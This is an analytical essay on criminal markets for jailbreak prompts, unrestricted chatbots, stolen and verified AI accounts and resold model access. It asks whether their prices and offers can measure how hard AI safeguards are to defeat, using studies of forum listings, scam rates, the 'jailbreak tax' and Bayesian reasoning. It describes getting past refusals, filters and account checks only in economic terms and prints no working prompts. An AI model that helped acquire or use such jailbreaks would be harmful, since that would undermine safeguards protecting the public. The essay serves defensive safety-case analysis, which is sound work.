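| Several competing sellers | Yes, but many copy | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Repeat trade | Little | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Standard good | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Quick checking | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

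Of these markets, the one for jailbreak prompts has prices that measure a defence least well. A seller can sell the same text repeatedly, and rivals can copy it. Prompts also aren't standardized, because one may work on one model but not another, or for phishing emails but not malware. A buyer can test a prompt within minutes, but usually only after paying, since a seller who shows the prompt has given it away. One successful answer also doesn't prove that the prompt will work again, and a novice may not notice that a technical answer is wrong.

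Prices for unrestricted chatbots are a somewhat better measure, because customers renew their subscriptions and can try some products first, as with Kriminal's free plan. But all the customers share the same jailbreak, and the seller can switch to another model without telling them, much as the seller of an exploit kit can replace one exploit with another. Charging by the message doesn't solve this, because Kriminal's 10 cents pays for another use of Grok rather than for finding another way past its safeguards.

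Stolen accounts look more like the fake Twitter accounts, since buyers can compare subscription plans and log in to check that an account works. But the thief had to get past the owner's security rather than the AI company's sign-up checks. If infostealers spread to more computers, stolen accounts may become cheaper even though the AI company's safeguards are as strong as before.

New verified accounts come closest to meeting all six conditions. Somebody has to pass the AI company's checks for each account the seller opens, just as a seller of Google accounts needs a new verification for each one. An analyst could estimate the cost of one check by comparing the prices of accounts with and without it, as the Twitter study did for email confirmation. If an ordinary new account sells for $4 and one that has passed an identity check sells for $16, the check adds about $12 to the price, including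 any extra profit. If the company makes the check stricter and the difference rises to $20, the stricter check is a plausible explanation.

An analyst would still have to correct these invented prices for accounts that don't work when delivered, as with the Twitter prices. The analyst would also have to correct for free credit, because $100 of credit makes an account worth more regardless of identity checks. The price must be for a whole account, because a reseller who serves 50 customers through one account can divide the cost of verification among them.

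Even a very informative price for verified accounts measures only the cost of getting past account checks and replacing banned accounts. The price evidence on refusals and filters comes mainly from prompts and chatbots, whose prices track cost least closely.

That connection could become stronger if developers blocked jailbreaks faster. In 2010, websites changed their CAPTCHAs so quickly that reusable software rarely paid for itself, which left most of the market to workers who charged for each answer. If a jailbreak stopped working soon after its first use, a seller would have to find a new one for almost every customer and charge enough to cover that work each time. As long as one jailbreak can serve hundreds of subscribers for weeks, the trade is more like the sale of the $6,500 CAPTCHA program.

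## Fraudulent offers and misdescribed goods

The third premise of the argument from prices is that buyers get what sellers describe. Even a price that closely tracks the cost of a defense can mislead a buyer who pays it and gets nothing. This premise matters most for the upper bound, the inference that a safeguard won't stop an attacker for long if a working jailbreak costs $60. An advertisement supports that bound only if the seller has a working jailbreak and delivers it.

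### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of such markets, with used cars as its main example. In a version with dollar values, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see how good each car was, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

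But only the owners know how good their cars are, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Suppose that price is $1,000. Owners whose cars are worth more than that to them won't sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars stop selling, and the average car is then worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell.

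Akerlof applied the model to dishonesty. Swindlers harm the public beyond the money they take, because they also drive out honest trade that would have benefited both sides.

In a hypothetical jailbreak market, honest sellers need at least $50 per sale, and buyers would pay up to $80 for a jailbreak they knew would work. If half of the sellers are swindlers and buyers can't tell them apart from the honest ones, a jailbreak is worth only $40 to a buyer, so the honest sellers leave. The swindlers have almost no costs and can keep advertising at $40 as long as new buyers arrive. An analyst who collected the advertisements would see many jailbreaks offered at low prices, but none of them would work.

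### Rippers and asking prices

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) argued that the online chat channels where criminals traded stolen credit cards were markets of this kind. Card numbers sold there for $0.50 to $12, even when the available balance was several thousand dollars. A thief had no obvious reason to sell something worth $2,000 for 50 cents.

Herley and Florêncio argued in part that many sellers were "rippers", who take payment and deliver nothing. Buyers who expect to meet rippers pay less for everything, so Herley and Florêncio compare the risk to a tax on every purchase. Their example uses a typical fraud loss of $350 per stolen card. If banks block 90% of fraud, a genuine card number is worth $35 to a criminal. If it sells for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, each purchase must bring in $7 on average, so one number in five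 must be genuine and rippers must be selling the other four. Out of 1,000 sales, rippers would collect $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

The 80% figure is illustrative and depends heavily on how much fraud the banks are assumed to block. If they blocked 98%, a genuine number would be worth $7, and the $3.50 price would be consistent with no cheating.

Herley and Florêncio's criticism of asking prices doesn't depend on that figure. None of the studies they reviewed had confirmed a completed sale. The security company Symantec added up the asking prices of all the card numbers it saw, which came to $163 million, and estimated that the cards were potentially worth $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio pointed out that such totals include goods nobody bought and goods that didn't exist. Sellers who ask the highest prices and make the fewest sales also have the greatest effect on the average asking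 price.

Fraud can distort prices in either direction. Unsold and nonexistent goods can raise the average asking price, while distrust lowers what buyers will pay. A jailbreak might be cheap because buyers expect sellers to cheat them, even if the safeguard is strong.

Distrust also affects what people offer in public. Criminals can avoid rippers by trading only with partners they have found reliable. Herley and Florêncio concluded that the open channels mostly attracted newcomers, rippers, and people selling things they couldn't profit from themselves.

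### Escrow, reviews and trial copies

Criminal markets have changed since then. *Then and Now* (Allodi, Corradin and Massacci) compared a failed forum for stolen credit cards with a thriving one for exploits and other attack tools. It found that the successful market's rules resembled those of legitimate markets such as eBay, and concluded that criminals had learned how to make trade work. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that underground forums must solve problems such as cheating after payment to support real trade.

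Paying through escrow instead of directly makes it harder for a seller to take the money and disappear, but escrow works less well for disputes about quality. If a jailbreak works on the day of the sale and stops working a week later, the escrow service has to decide whether the seller cheated or the developer fixed the vulnerability.

Reviews gave buyers of AI crime services some useful information in 2023. Four of the services that Lin and colleagues studied (Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT) received consistently good reviews, and the researchers obtained all four. But a lack of complaints was little evidence that a service was genuine, because none of the pages advertising the services carried a scam report, even though users had complained elsewhere about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD.

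A long history on a forum did not guarantee that a seller would deliver, either. WormGPT's seller had the oldest account of any seller in the study, dating from January 2021, but did not deliver what the researchers paid for. Herley and Florêncio had noted a related weakness in the chat channels, where a seller with a bad reputation could start again under a new name.

Trial copies let buyers check the product before paying. Lin and colleagues list three services that offered them: XXXGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT. They obtained a working copy of each, whether free or paid for. None of the services that took their money and sent nothing had offered a trial. This fits the idea that honest sellers have little to lose by showing their product, but a seller could run the trial on a good model and then give paying customers a cheaper one.

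### Ten paid orders

Lin and colleagues first asked each seller for a free copy and paid only if the seller refused. They received two services free and bought seven others. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically after payment, but access never arrived. DarkBERT's vendor refused to sell to them.

Seven of the ten paid orders therefore produced something. If the researchers paid the 2023 asking prices, however, roughly half of their money bought nothing, because all three failed orders were for fairly expensive monthly subscriptions. One month of all three came to about $415. The seven purchases that arrived came to between $356 and $445, depending on which of the three services with trial copies the researchers had to pay for.

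Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and counted 84 payments to them between July 20 and September 12, 2023, worth an estimated $28,325. They report that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, so the payments are good evidence that people wanted the product. The payments don't show that buyers received it. Some may have, but the researchers also paid WormGPT's seller, and their payment may be one of the 84.

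The dollar figure is probably too high. At $26,783 for 0.241 bitcoin, it implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded at only $26,000 to $30,000 during those weeks. The bitcoin and ether together were worth roughly $11,000 at the time, which would still be a good return for a seller who delivered nothing. The lower total works out to about $130 per payment, close to WormGPT's monthly price of €109.

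### The expected cost of a working purchase

The delivery rate, d, is the share of paid purchases that yield the good described. A buyer who keeps ordering until something arrives places one order and, with probability 1 − d, has to start again. The average number of orders, N, is therefore

N = 1 + (1 − d)N

which gives N = 1/d. If every seller charges p, the expected outlay per working purchase is

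p/d

With seven deliveries from ten orders, a $60 jailbreak costs $86 on average.

With only ten orders, a standard 95% confidence interval for the delivery rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the expected outlay could be about $65 to $170. The orders were also not a random sample of what a criminal would buy. All the one-time purchases arrived. Among monthly subscriptions, the researchers received either two of the five they paid for or three of six, depending on whether XXXGPT was one of their free copies. At those rates, the expected outlay on a $60 subscription would be $120 to $150.

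The formula also assumes that swindlers and honest sellers charge the same. If honest sellers charge p and swindlers charge r, the buyer pays p once and loses r on each failed order, of which there are (1 − d)/d on average. The expected outlay is then

p + r(1 − d)/d

The three services that failed to deliver charged about $138 a month on average. If sellers deliver 70% of orders (d = 0.7), a buyer looking for a $60 subscription would first lose about $59 on failed orders, on average, for a total of about $119.

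However, a buyer who finds an honest seller can keep buying from that seller. If 70% of sellers deliver and all charge $60, the search adds about $26 on average to the first month's cost and nothing afterward. A year's subscription then costs $746 instead of $720. Fraud therefore matters much more to an attacker who needs one month of access than to one who stays with the same seller, provided that the seller's jailbreak keeps working.

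The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 to spend, so the lost time probably matters more than the lost money. If each order takes five days before the buyer receives the goods or gives up on it, the average wait is about a week at a 70% delivery rate. At a 20% rate, the average wait is 25 days, and the buyer might well quit first.

The delivery rate can also depend on the strength of the safeguards, even if the asking price does not. Suppose five swindlers advertise jailbreaks for a model, however strong its safeguards are. If the safeguards are weak, 20 honest sellers also offer jailbreaks, and 80% of orders arrive. If the safeguards are strong, only one honest seller has a jailbreak, and a buyer choosing at random succeeds one time in six. If every seller charges $60, a buyer can expect to spend $75 to get a working jailbreak when the safeguards are weak and $360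 when they are strong. Asking prices alone would not show this difference, just as list prices for fake Twitter accounts did not show the effect of the mass suspensions.

Whether an order counts as delivered depends on what the buyer needs. Lin and colleagues tested the nine services they obtained on requests for phishing websites. Every page EscapeGPT produced worked in a browser, but no other service produced working pages more than a third of the time. Only one of the ten paid orders would therefore satisfy an attacker who needs working pages reliably, and at that rate the attacker would expect to spend $600 to get a reliable $60 service. An attacker willing to repeat a request several times could use some of the others.

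The services also failed at a harder task that their sellers had advertised. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for code to exploit two specific vulnerabilities, using requests from the sellers' own advertisements, and got 50 programs. Of these, 22 compiled, and none worked against the target software. Most contained no attempt at an exploit, and some only printed a description of the vulnerability. Seven programs did work on deliberately insecure training software, so the services could produce basic attacks.

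### Resold access to the wrong model

Buyers of resold access usually get answers, but these may not come from the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code accompanying academic papers for unofficial resellers. They found 17, which researchers had used in 187 papers, and tested three in depth. They checked eight models at each, giving 24 endpoints, or combinations of reseller and model.

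The main identity check sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed because their answers looked more like another model's. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. Zhang and colleagues tested the check on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three dishonest. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a dishonest one 5% of the time. If the check works as well on real resellers, fewer than one of the 11 failures should be a false alarm.

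In the most striking failures, two of the three resellers sold access to "GPT-5", but the answers most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price, and the other charged 71% of it. If the cheaper one really supplied GLM-4-9B, its apparent 29% discount was a large markup on a model that anyone can download for free.

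But the match with GLM-4-9B is not certain. On difficult competition mathematics problems, the two suspect versions of GPT-5 scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done much worse. The check may have misidentified the substitute, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models. In a separate statistical test, the answers also differed from those of the official GPT-5, so the evidence that the resellers' versions were not the official model is stronger than the evidence that they were GLM-4-9B.

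Seven of the 11 failures matched a smaller or older model than the one advertised, or a version without extended reasoning. Those seven are 29% of the endpoints, which is a better estimate than the full failure rate of how often customers received a weaker model. The other four matched a newer or more capable model. For example, access sold as GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to give away a more expensive model, so the check may have confused closely related models in some of these cases.

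Customers can also get the model they paid for but with worse performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have limited the model's reasoning to save money. They found no relationship between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

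Jailbreaks can behave differently on resold access too. One technique scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale against the official Gemini 2.5 Flash but only about 0.67 through the resellers. If a criminal buys a jailbreak from one trader and access from another, the two may not work well together, even if both traders deliver.

These were services that academic researchers used, not offers on criminal forums, and the detailed results cover only three resellers between September and December 2025. Criminal resellers might cheat more, because their customers can't complain to anyone, or less, because they have stolen keys and don't have to pay for the real model. Still, Zhang and colleagues show that a reseller can attract many technically skilled customers without reliably providing the model it advertises. It is therefore risky to treat a forum's price for "Claude access" as the price of using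 the real model.

### The jailbreak tax

Even if the seller is honest and the model is the right one, a jailbreak can make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then used eight types of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

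tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the jailbreak tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 25%. The calculation excludes questions the model still refuses, so it measures only the quality of the answers the model gives.

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, was as high as 92% on grade-school mathematics for the worst jailbreak, while other jailbreaks had almost no effect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. The researchers tested that model by rewording mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that its existing safety training would lead it to refuse them. Jailbreaks that got past refusals more often were not consistently better or worse at preserving accuracy. A buyer who sees fluent, detailed answers from a jailbroken model therefore can't assume they are as good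 as the model could give.

More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

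The two studies differ on whether better models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found similar losses in all of them. Zhu and colleagues used newer models and different jailbreaks, and they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their figures are probably the better guide to what a skilled attacker can get from a leading model today, while a novice who asks each question once may get worse answers.

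Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on jailbreaks worsening a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. This supports the pessimistic assumption in Clymer and colleagues' simulation that a universal jailbreak makes the assistant as useful as if it had no safeguards. The assumption may still be too pessimistic for some kinds of work. In a preliminary test on a task where the model had to act as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

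### Adjusting a price for quality

To compare two jailbroken services, an analyst can calculate what each charges per correct answer. Suppose a subscription costs p and allows n messages. Let s be the share of requests that get an answer, b the model's normal accuracy, and t the jailbreak tax. The price per correct answer is

p / (n × s × b × (1 − t))

Kriminal's cheapest paid plan works out at about 6.5 cents a message. Its model's actual performance is unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that it answers 60% of requests and normally gets 80% of its answers right. Each correct answer then costs about 15 cents if jailbreaking causes a 7.7% relative loss of accuracy, and about 20 cents if the loss is 33.1%.

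An analyst can account for fraud by replacing p with the expected spending for the first month. After that, a buyer who has found an honest seller pays only p.

This adjustment works when each answer is useful by itself and the buyer can tell which ones are right. A criminal who asks for a short program can run it and ask again if it fails, so lower quality may cost only a few cents more per correct answer. A novice working on a weapon may not be able to check an answer, and one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

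For a project of k steps that must all be right, the chance that the model makes no mistake is roughly

(b × (1 − t))^k

if errors at different steps are independent. With ten steps and a normal accuracy of 95% per step, the chance is 60% without a tax. A 7.7% tax lowers it to 27%, and a 33.1% tax lowers it to about 1%. The same jailbreak at the same price could therefore be a bargain for somebody writing phishing emails and nearly worthless to a novice attempting a long technical project.

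## Few observations and missing offers

The fourth premise of the argument from prices is that the offers researchers see are representative of those sellers make. Nobody has a list of every jailbreak on sale, so analysts work from whatever researchers happened to find. Almost all the known prices from 2023 come from a single study, and most later ones come from security companies that each examined one or two products. When researchers find nobody selling a jailbreak for a particular model, strong safeguards are only one of several possible reasons.

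### The size of the record

Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, but only 25 advertised a malicious AI service. The researchers had searched for 145 keywords related to language models between late November 2022 and October 2023, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked them by hand. The 25 listings came from five of the nine sites and covered 14 services from 11 vendors.

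One vendor posted 11 of the 25 listings, so an average over listings would depend heavily on that vendor's prices. Suppose that vendor asks $200 a month and the other ten vendors ask $50. The average is $116 per listing but only about $64 per vendor. An analyst should count each vendor once, which leaves at most 11 observations.

Eight of the 14 services charged by the month. If those eight were a random sample of the market, the median monthly price would lie between about $80 and $120, with 93% confidence. That range is fairly narrow for such a small sample, but it accounts only for chance. Lin and colleagues found these services because their vendors advertised openly, and they warn that relying on observable services may have biased their results.

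Later studies add less evidence than their size suggests. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings by searching for the names of uncensored models, of which 32 were relevant. All three forums they searched were among the nine in the earlier study, and WormGPT appears in both sets of results, so the two samples are not independent.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud communities on a dark-web forum. Only 0.30% mentioned AI, and the researchers counted 109 matches for the names of malicious chatbots. They searched for five names, all of services that Lin and colleagues had recorded in 2023. Xanthorox and Kriminal were not on the list, so the count would not include a post that mentioned only one of those. The forum hosts discussion,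 not sales, so the data provide no series of prices.

### How listings distort prices

Nearly all the recorded prices are asking prices. For the 14 services of 2023, the only sales data are the 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses, and some of the buyers may have received nothing.

Listings also outlast the products they advertise. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine services Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. WormGPT's seller had announced the end of the project, but its sales website was still online in June 2024. Anyone who collected prices that month could have recorded €109 for a product the seller had withdrawn.

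Two of the 14 prices were in a forum's own tokens. Converting them to dollars requires an exchange rate, which may not reflect what the tokens cost the buyer. If members can earn tokens by taking part in the forum, a regular might pay no cash for a jailbreak prompt, while a newcomer would have to buy the tokens or spend weeks earning them.

A jailbreak's price is harder to work out when it is sold in a bundle. *A Bulletproof Business?* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) examines Telegram advertisements for hosting, proxies and other infrastructure that criminals rent. Among sellers with at least five such advertisements, 79% offered more than one kind of service. AI traders also combine goods, as when Storm-2139 sold stolen access together with a way past the filters. Suppose a bundle of hosting, a stolen account and a jailbreak costs $100, and the hosting and account cost $60 in total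 when bought separately. The jailbreak seems to cost $40, but if the bundle includes a $20 discount, the jailbreak would cost $60 on its own.

In the same Telegram study, a single community carried 50.3% of the 207,244 messages that the researchers' software classified as infrastructure advertisements, while the median community with any such messages had 11. Researchers who missed that one community would have missed half of the advertisements. The trade in AI goods may be less concentrated, but nobody seems to have measured how concentrated it is.

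### Closed forums and security companies

Some sellers avoid places that researchers can easily enter. Campobasso and colleagues spent two years gaining access to underground forums and monitoring them. At least five of the 23 they studied required an invitation, a screening interview or an upfront payment. To find out where people with real goods had traded, they searched all 23 for the aliases of indicted cybercriminals. The aliases were more likely to appear on forums that verified sellers and whose administrators stayed out of the trading.

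The easiest prices to collect may therefore come from the least reliable sellers. Private sales aren't necessarily more expensive, though, because a seller with regular customers doesn't have to advertise.

Serious traders appear to discuss AI in places that open-forum research would miss. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analyzed more than 160 forum conversations from a threat-intelligence platform, a commercial service that monitors criminals. The conversations covered seven months, according to Schneier on Security's *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*. Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, reports that several elite forums had opened sections for AI.

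Much of the recent price data comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that this gives the companies a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. A product's name can also serve as marketing. Collier and Clayton make this argument in *Not just BANAL* about the names that companies and researchers give to cyber threats.

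These incentives do not always lead to alarming conclusions. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, from the security company Sophos, reported that many forum users remained skeptical of AI. One of the Dupont study's three authors works for the security company Flare Systems, and Hughes and colleagues say the study found very little successful use of custom criminal AI products.

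A bigger problem for price data may be that companies have little reason to publish a search that found nothing. A company can write a popular article about finding a $60 jailbreak for a well-known model, but it probably won't mention a month-long search that found no seller. Outsiders therefore see the successful searches without knowing how many failed.

### The Cambridge study

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB instead of company data. CrimeBB is an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread that had a match and had started since November 1, 2022, the beginning of the month in which ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025. Many have little to do with AI, because a single matching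 post was enough to include the whole thread.

They chose about 3,200 threads to read closely, in three ways:

- They took 300 at random, spread over time and across forums.
- They took another 300 from groups that software had formed by topic.
- They used a language model to pick out threads about coding or hacking with AI, which gave 2,603.

One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. Using several methods mattered because the language model's selection alone was misleading. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but they were mostly long discussions of coding, while in the other two samples different uses of AI were much more common.

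The topic software also gives a rough idea of volume. Eleven of its 122 topics concerned AI, including one on reselling OpenAI credit and one on WormGPT and jailbreaks, and these topics never had more than 100 threads a month. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six forum boards devoted to AI.

Hughes and colleagues use "Dark AI" to mean chatbots that sellers advertise as jailbroken or retrained for crime. Until late 2024, developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums. Forum members speculated about them at length and often asked for free access, but said little about using them. Those who had tried one often reported that it wrote poor code unless the user was an expert. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build working tools.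 The apparent developers of one famous product admitted that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

Interest in these products declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. This became harder, and from late 2024 they complained that working methods were difficult to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many thought, however, that the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker safeguards. Some switched to open models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse by beginners harder, even when people can get around them.

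The researchers later extended the data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They read 575 closely and found that forum members had begun to use Claude widely for ordinary programming. Jailbreaking was still a major concern, and the methods had become more elaborate. Obvious scams had also increased, mostly fake resale of Claude access or upgrades. However, a language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads, so this update depends heavily on a method that had given a misleading picture when used alone.

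### What the forums imply about demand

The Cambridge findings suggest that low prices for criminal chatbots partly reflect weak demand. Customers who expect poor code, and who can ask for a free copy, won't pay much for a subscription even if the jailbreak behind it was expensive to find. Hughes and colleagues did find a lively trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots, which members bought partly because they kept reaching their usage limits. Much of what these buyers wanted, such as help with generic code, needed no jailbreak.

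The short life of public jailbreaks also affects what a seller has to charge. The small service in the earlier example has to charge $60 a month to break even if its $5,000 jailbreak lasts two months, and about $445 if it lasts only a week. Real subscriptions cost much less than $445, so sellers may have more customers than in the example, find new jailbreaks cheaply, or use models with weaker safeguards. They may also keep a jailbreak working longer by hiding it on their own servers, where developers are less likely to see it than on a public forum.

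All this evidence comes from forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that members may discuss useful methods only in private, and that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. They argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, guides and tools for using it would have spread to the open forums by now. That argument is reasonable for large changes that affect many criminals, but much weaker for a single valuable jailbreak, because its owner has good reason to keep it off the forums.

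### Why an offer might be missing

An analyst who searches for a jailbreak of a particular model may find nobody selling one. This absence has at least five possible explanations, with very different implications for an attacker.

| Explanation | Cost to a novice | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is hard to defeat | High | Have skilled testers try to defeat it |
| A free method already exists | Little more than time | Collect free methods and test them |
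| Sellers trade in private | High for a stranger, perhaps low for someone with contacts | Study closed forums, or records that police seize |
| Few people want one | Unknown | Look for requests from buyers |
| The search missed it | Unknown, possibly low | See how many known offers the same search finds |

Free methods may explain many of the missing offers. Of the 32 listings in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 20 promoted applications and 12 gave free instructions for building one. A seller would struggle to charge for something that other members of the same forum give away, so a safeguard that is very easy to defeat could have no paid offers.

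Lack of demand matters most for rare and serious crimes. Lin and colleagues studied cybercrime, so the lack of biological weapons jailbreaks in their data is weak evidence about how hard those are to develop. Even a search aimed at them might find none on sale, because selling them might not be profitable. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to develop and only five people would buy it, each has to pay at least $1,000 to cover this, and the seller also risks attracting the police. There might be no seller even if a specialist could develop the jailbreak in a few weeks.

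Searches also miss offers that are in plain view. Ricaldi and colleagues checked 50 Telegram messages that their software had classified as not advertising infrastructure and found that five did advertise it. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 3% to 22%. The researchers caution that this share does not show what fraction of all offers the software missed. But the software had rejected more than 900,000 messages, so even a low error rate would mean thousands of missed advertisements.

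Requests from buyers can make a missing offer more informative. If 50 people offer $500 for a working jailbreak and nobody supplies one, lack of demand cannot be the reason. Such requests resemble the unclaimed reward that Schechter proposed for measuring software security, although sellers might answer them privately. The complaints that Hughes and colleagues found came from people who wanted jailbreaks and had trouble getting them, so they are better evidence of strong safeguards than a lack of advertisements.

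### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an offer, or the lack of one, should change an analyst's mind. Suppose a safeguard is either "cheap to defeat", meaning that a novice could get a working jailbreak for less than $1,000, or "expensive to defeat". The analyst starts with even odds and searches the open forums. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if expensive) / (chance of the result if cheap)

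The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If the safeguard is cheap to defeat, the search finds no offer with probability 0.6. If it is expensive to defeat, the search finds no offer with probability 0.95 and a sham offer with probability 0.05.

If the analyst finds nothing, the odds in favor of "expensive" are 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. The chance that the safeguard is expensive to defeat rises only from 0.5 to about 0.61.

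If the analyst finds an offer, how strongly it suggests that the safeguard is cheap to defeat depends on how common shams are. The chance of finding an offer is 0.4 if the safeguard is cheap to defeat and 0.05 if it is expensive, so an offer favors "cheap" by 8 to 1. But if swindlers advertise so often that the chance of finding a sham offer is 0.3 when the safeguard is expensive to defeat, the ratio falls to 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3 to 1.

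| Result of the search | Chance if cheap | Chance if expensive | New chance of "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer, shams rare | 0.60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| No offer, shams common | 0.60 | 0.70 | 46% |
| Offer found, shams rare | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Offer found, shams common | 0.40 | 0.30 | 57% |

When sham offers are common, they weaken the evidence in both directions, because swindlers advertise whether or not anyone can defeat the safeguard. The 1.3 to 1 ratio may be slightly too low, since it is based on the assumption that the extra swindlers appear only when the safeguard is expensive to defeat. If they were equally active when it is cheap to defeat, an offer would become more likely in that case too, and the ratio would be about 1.9 to 1.

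A missing offer would be more informative if researchers could see private trade than if they searched the open forums perfectly. The 0.4 chance of finding an offer when a safeguard is cheap to defeat might, for example, combine an 80% chance that somebody sells a jailbreak, a 60% chance that the seller advertises openly, and an 85% chance that the search catches the advertisement. These multiply to about 0.41. A perfect search of the open forums would raise this to only 0.48, and finding nothing would then make it 65% likely that the safeguard is expensive to defeat, instead of 61%. If researchers could also see the private trade but still missed 15% of offers, that probability would be about 75%.

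Four searches that all found nothing would raise the chance of "expensive" to 86% if they were independent. But if the only seller trades in private, all four will miss the offer for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one.

### Using market evidence in a risk estimate

An analyst should record this evidence as a range, because neither an advertisement nor its absence gives a single figure for the cost. The simplest case is an offer that somebody has bought and tested. Suppose a $60 jailbreak works, 70% of similar orders arrive, and a novice needs 20 hours to find a seller and learn to use the product. If the novice's time is worth $25 an hour, the expected total is about $590. The novice's acquisition cost is therefore at most $590, and could be zero if a free method exists. Statisticians use the term "censored observation" for a measurement that gives only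 a limit.

A missing offer does not set even a limit on the cost of defeating a safeguard, so it should not be recorded as a high cost. It should only shift some probability from "cheap" to "expensive". An untested offer should shift some probability toward "cheap", but less if shams are common.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a model would cause $10 million of expected harm a year if its safeguards are cheap to defeat and $2 million if they are expensive to defeat. If the two cases are equally likely, the risk estimate is $6 million. Finding no offer in a search lowers the estimate to between $5.1 million and $5.7 million, depending on how common shams are. Finding an untested offer raises it to between $6.6 million and $9.1 million. The analyst should report the whole range, because choosing one end would mean claiming to know how many advertisements are shams.

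The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case would need to convert both scenarios into delays. In one, the attacker gets a working jailbreak within days, and in the other the delay is as long as the red team measured. The developer would then run the model with each delay. If the risk stays below the developer's threshold even with the shorter delay, more research on the market would not change the decision.

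If it does matter, the cheapest way to narrow the range is usually to buy the product and test it, which costs little more than the asking price. A working jailbreak shows that the offer is real. The purchase would also add to the ten paid orders from 2023, which are a poor guide to how often today's sellers deliver.

Researchers could also publish their unsuccessful searches, with the dates, places and search terms. Two teams that searched separately could then estimate how many offers both had missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 offers, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together the teams have seen 29 offers, so about 21 remain unseen. The method assumes every offer is equally easy to find, so it would underestimate the number that sellers keep private. For those, researchers need records from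 inside closed markets, such as the data dumps Campobasso and colleagues used to study forums that had shut down.

Knowing how many customers paid would narrow the range for discovery costs, and even a minimum is useful. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for one role-play chatbot built on uncensored models.

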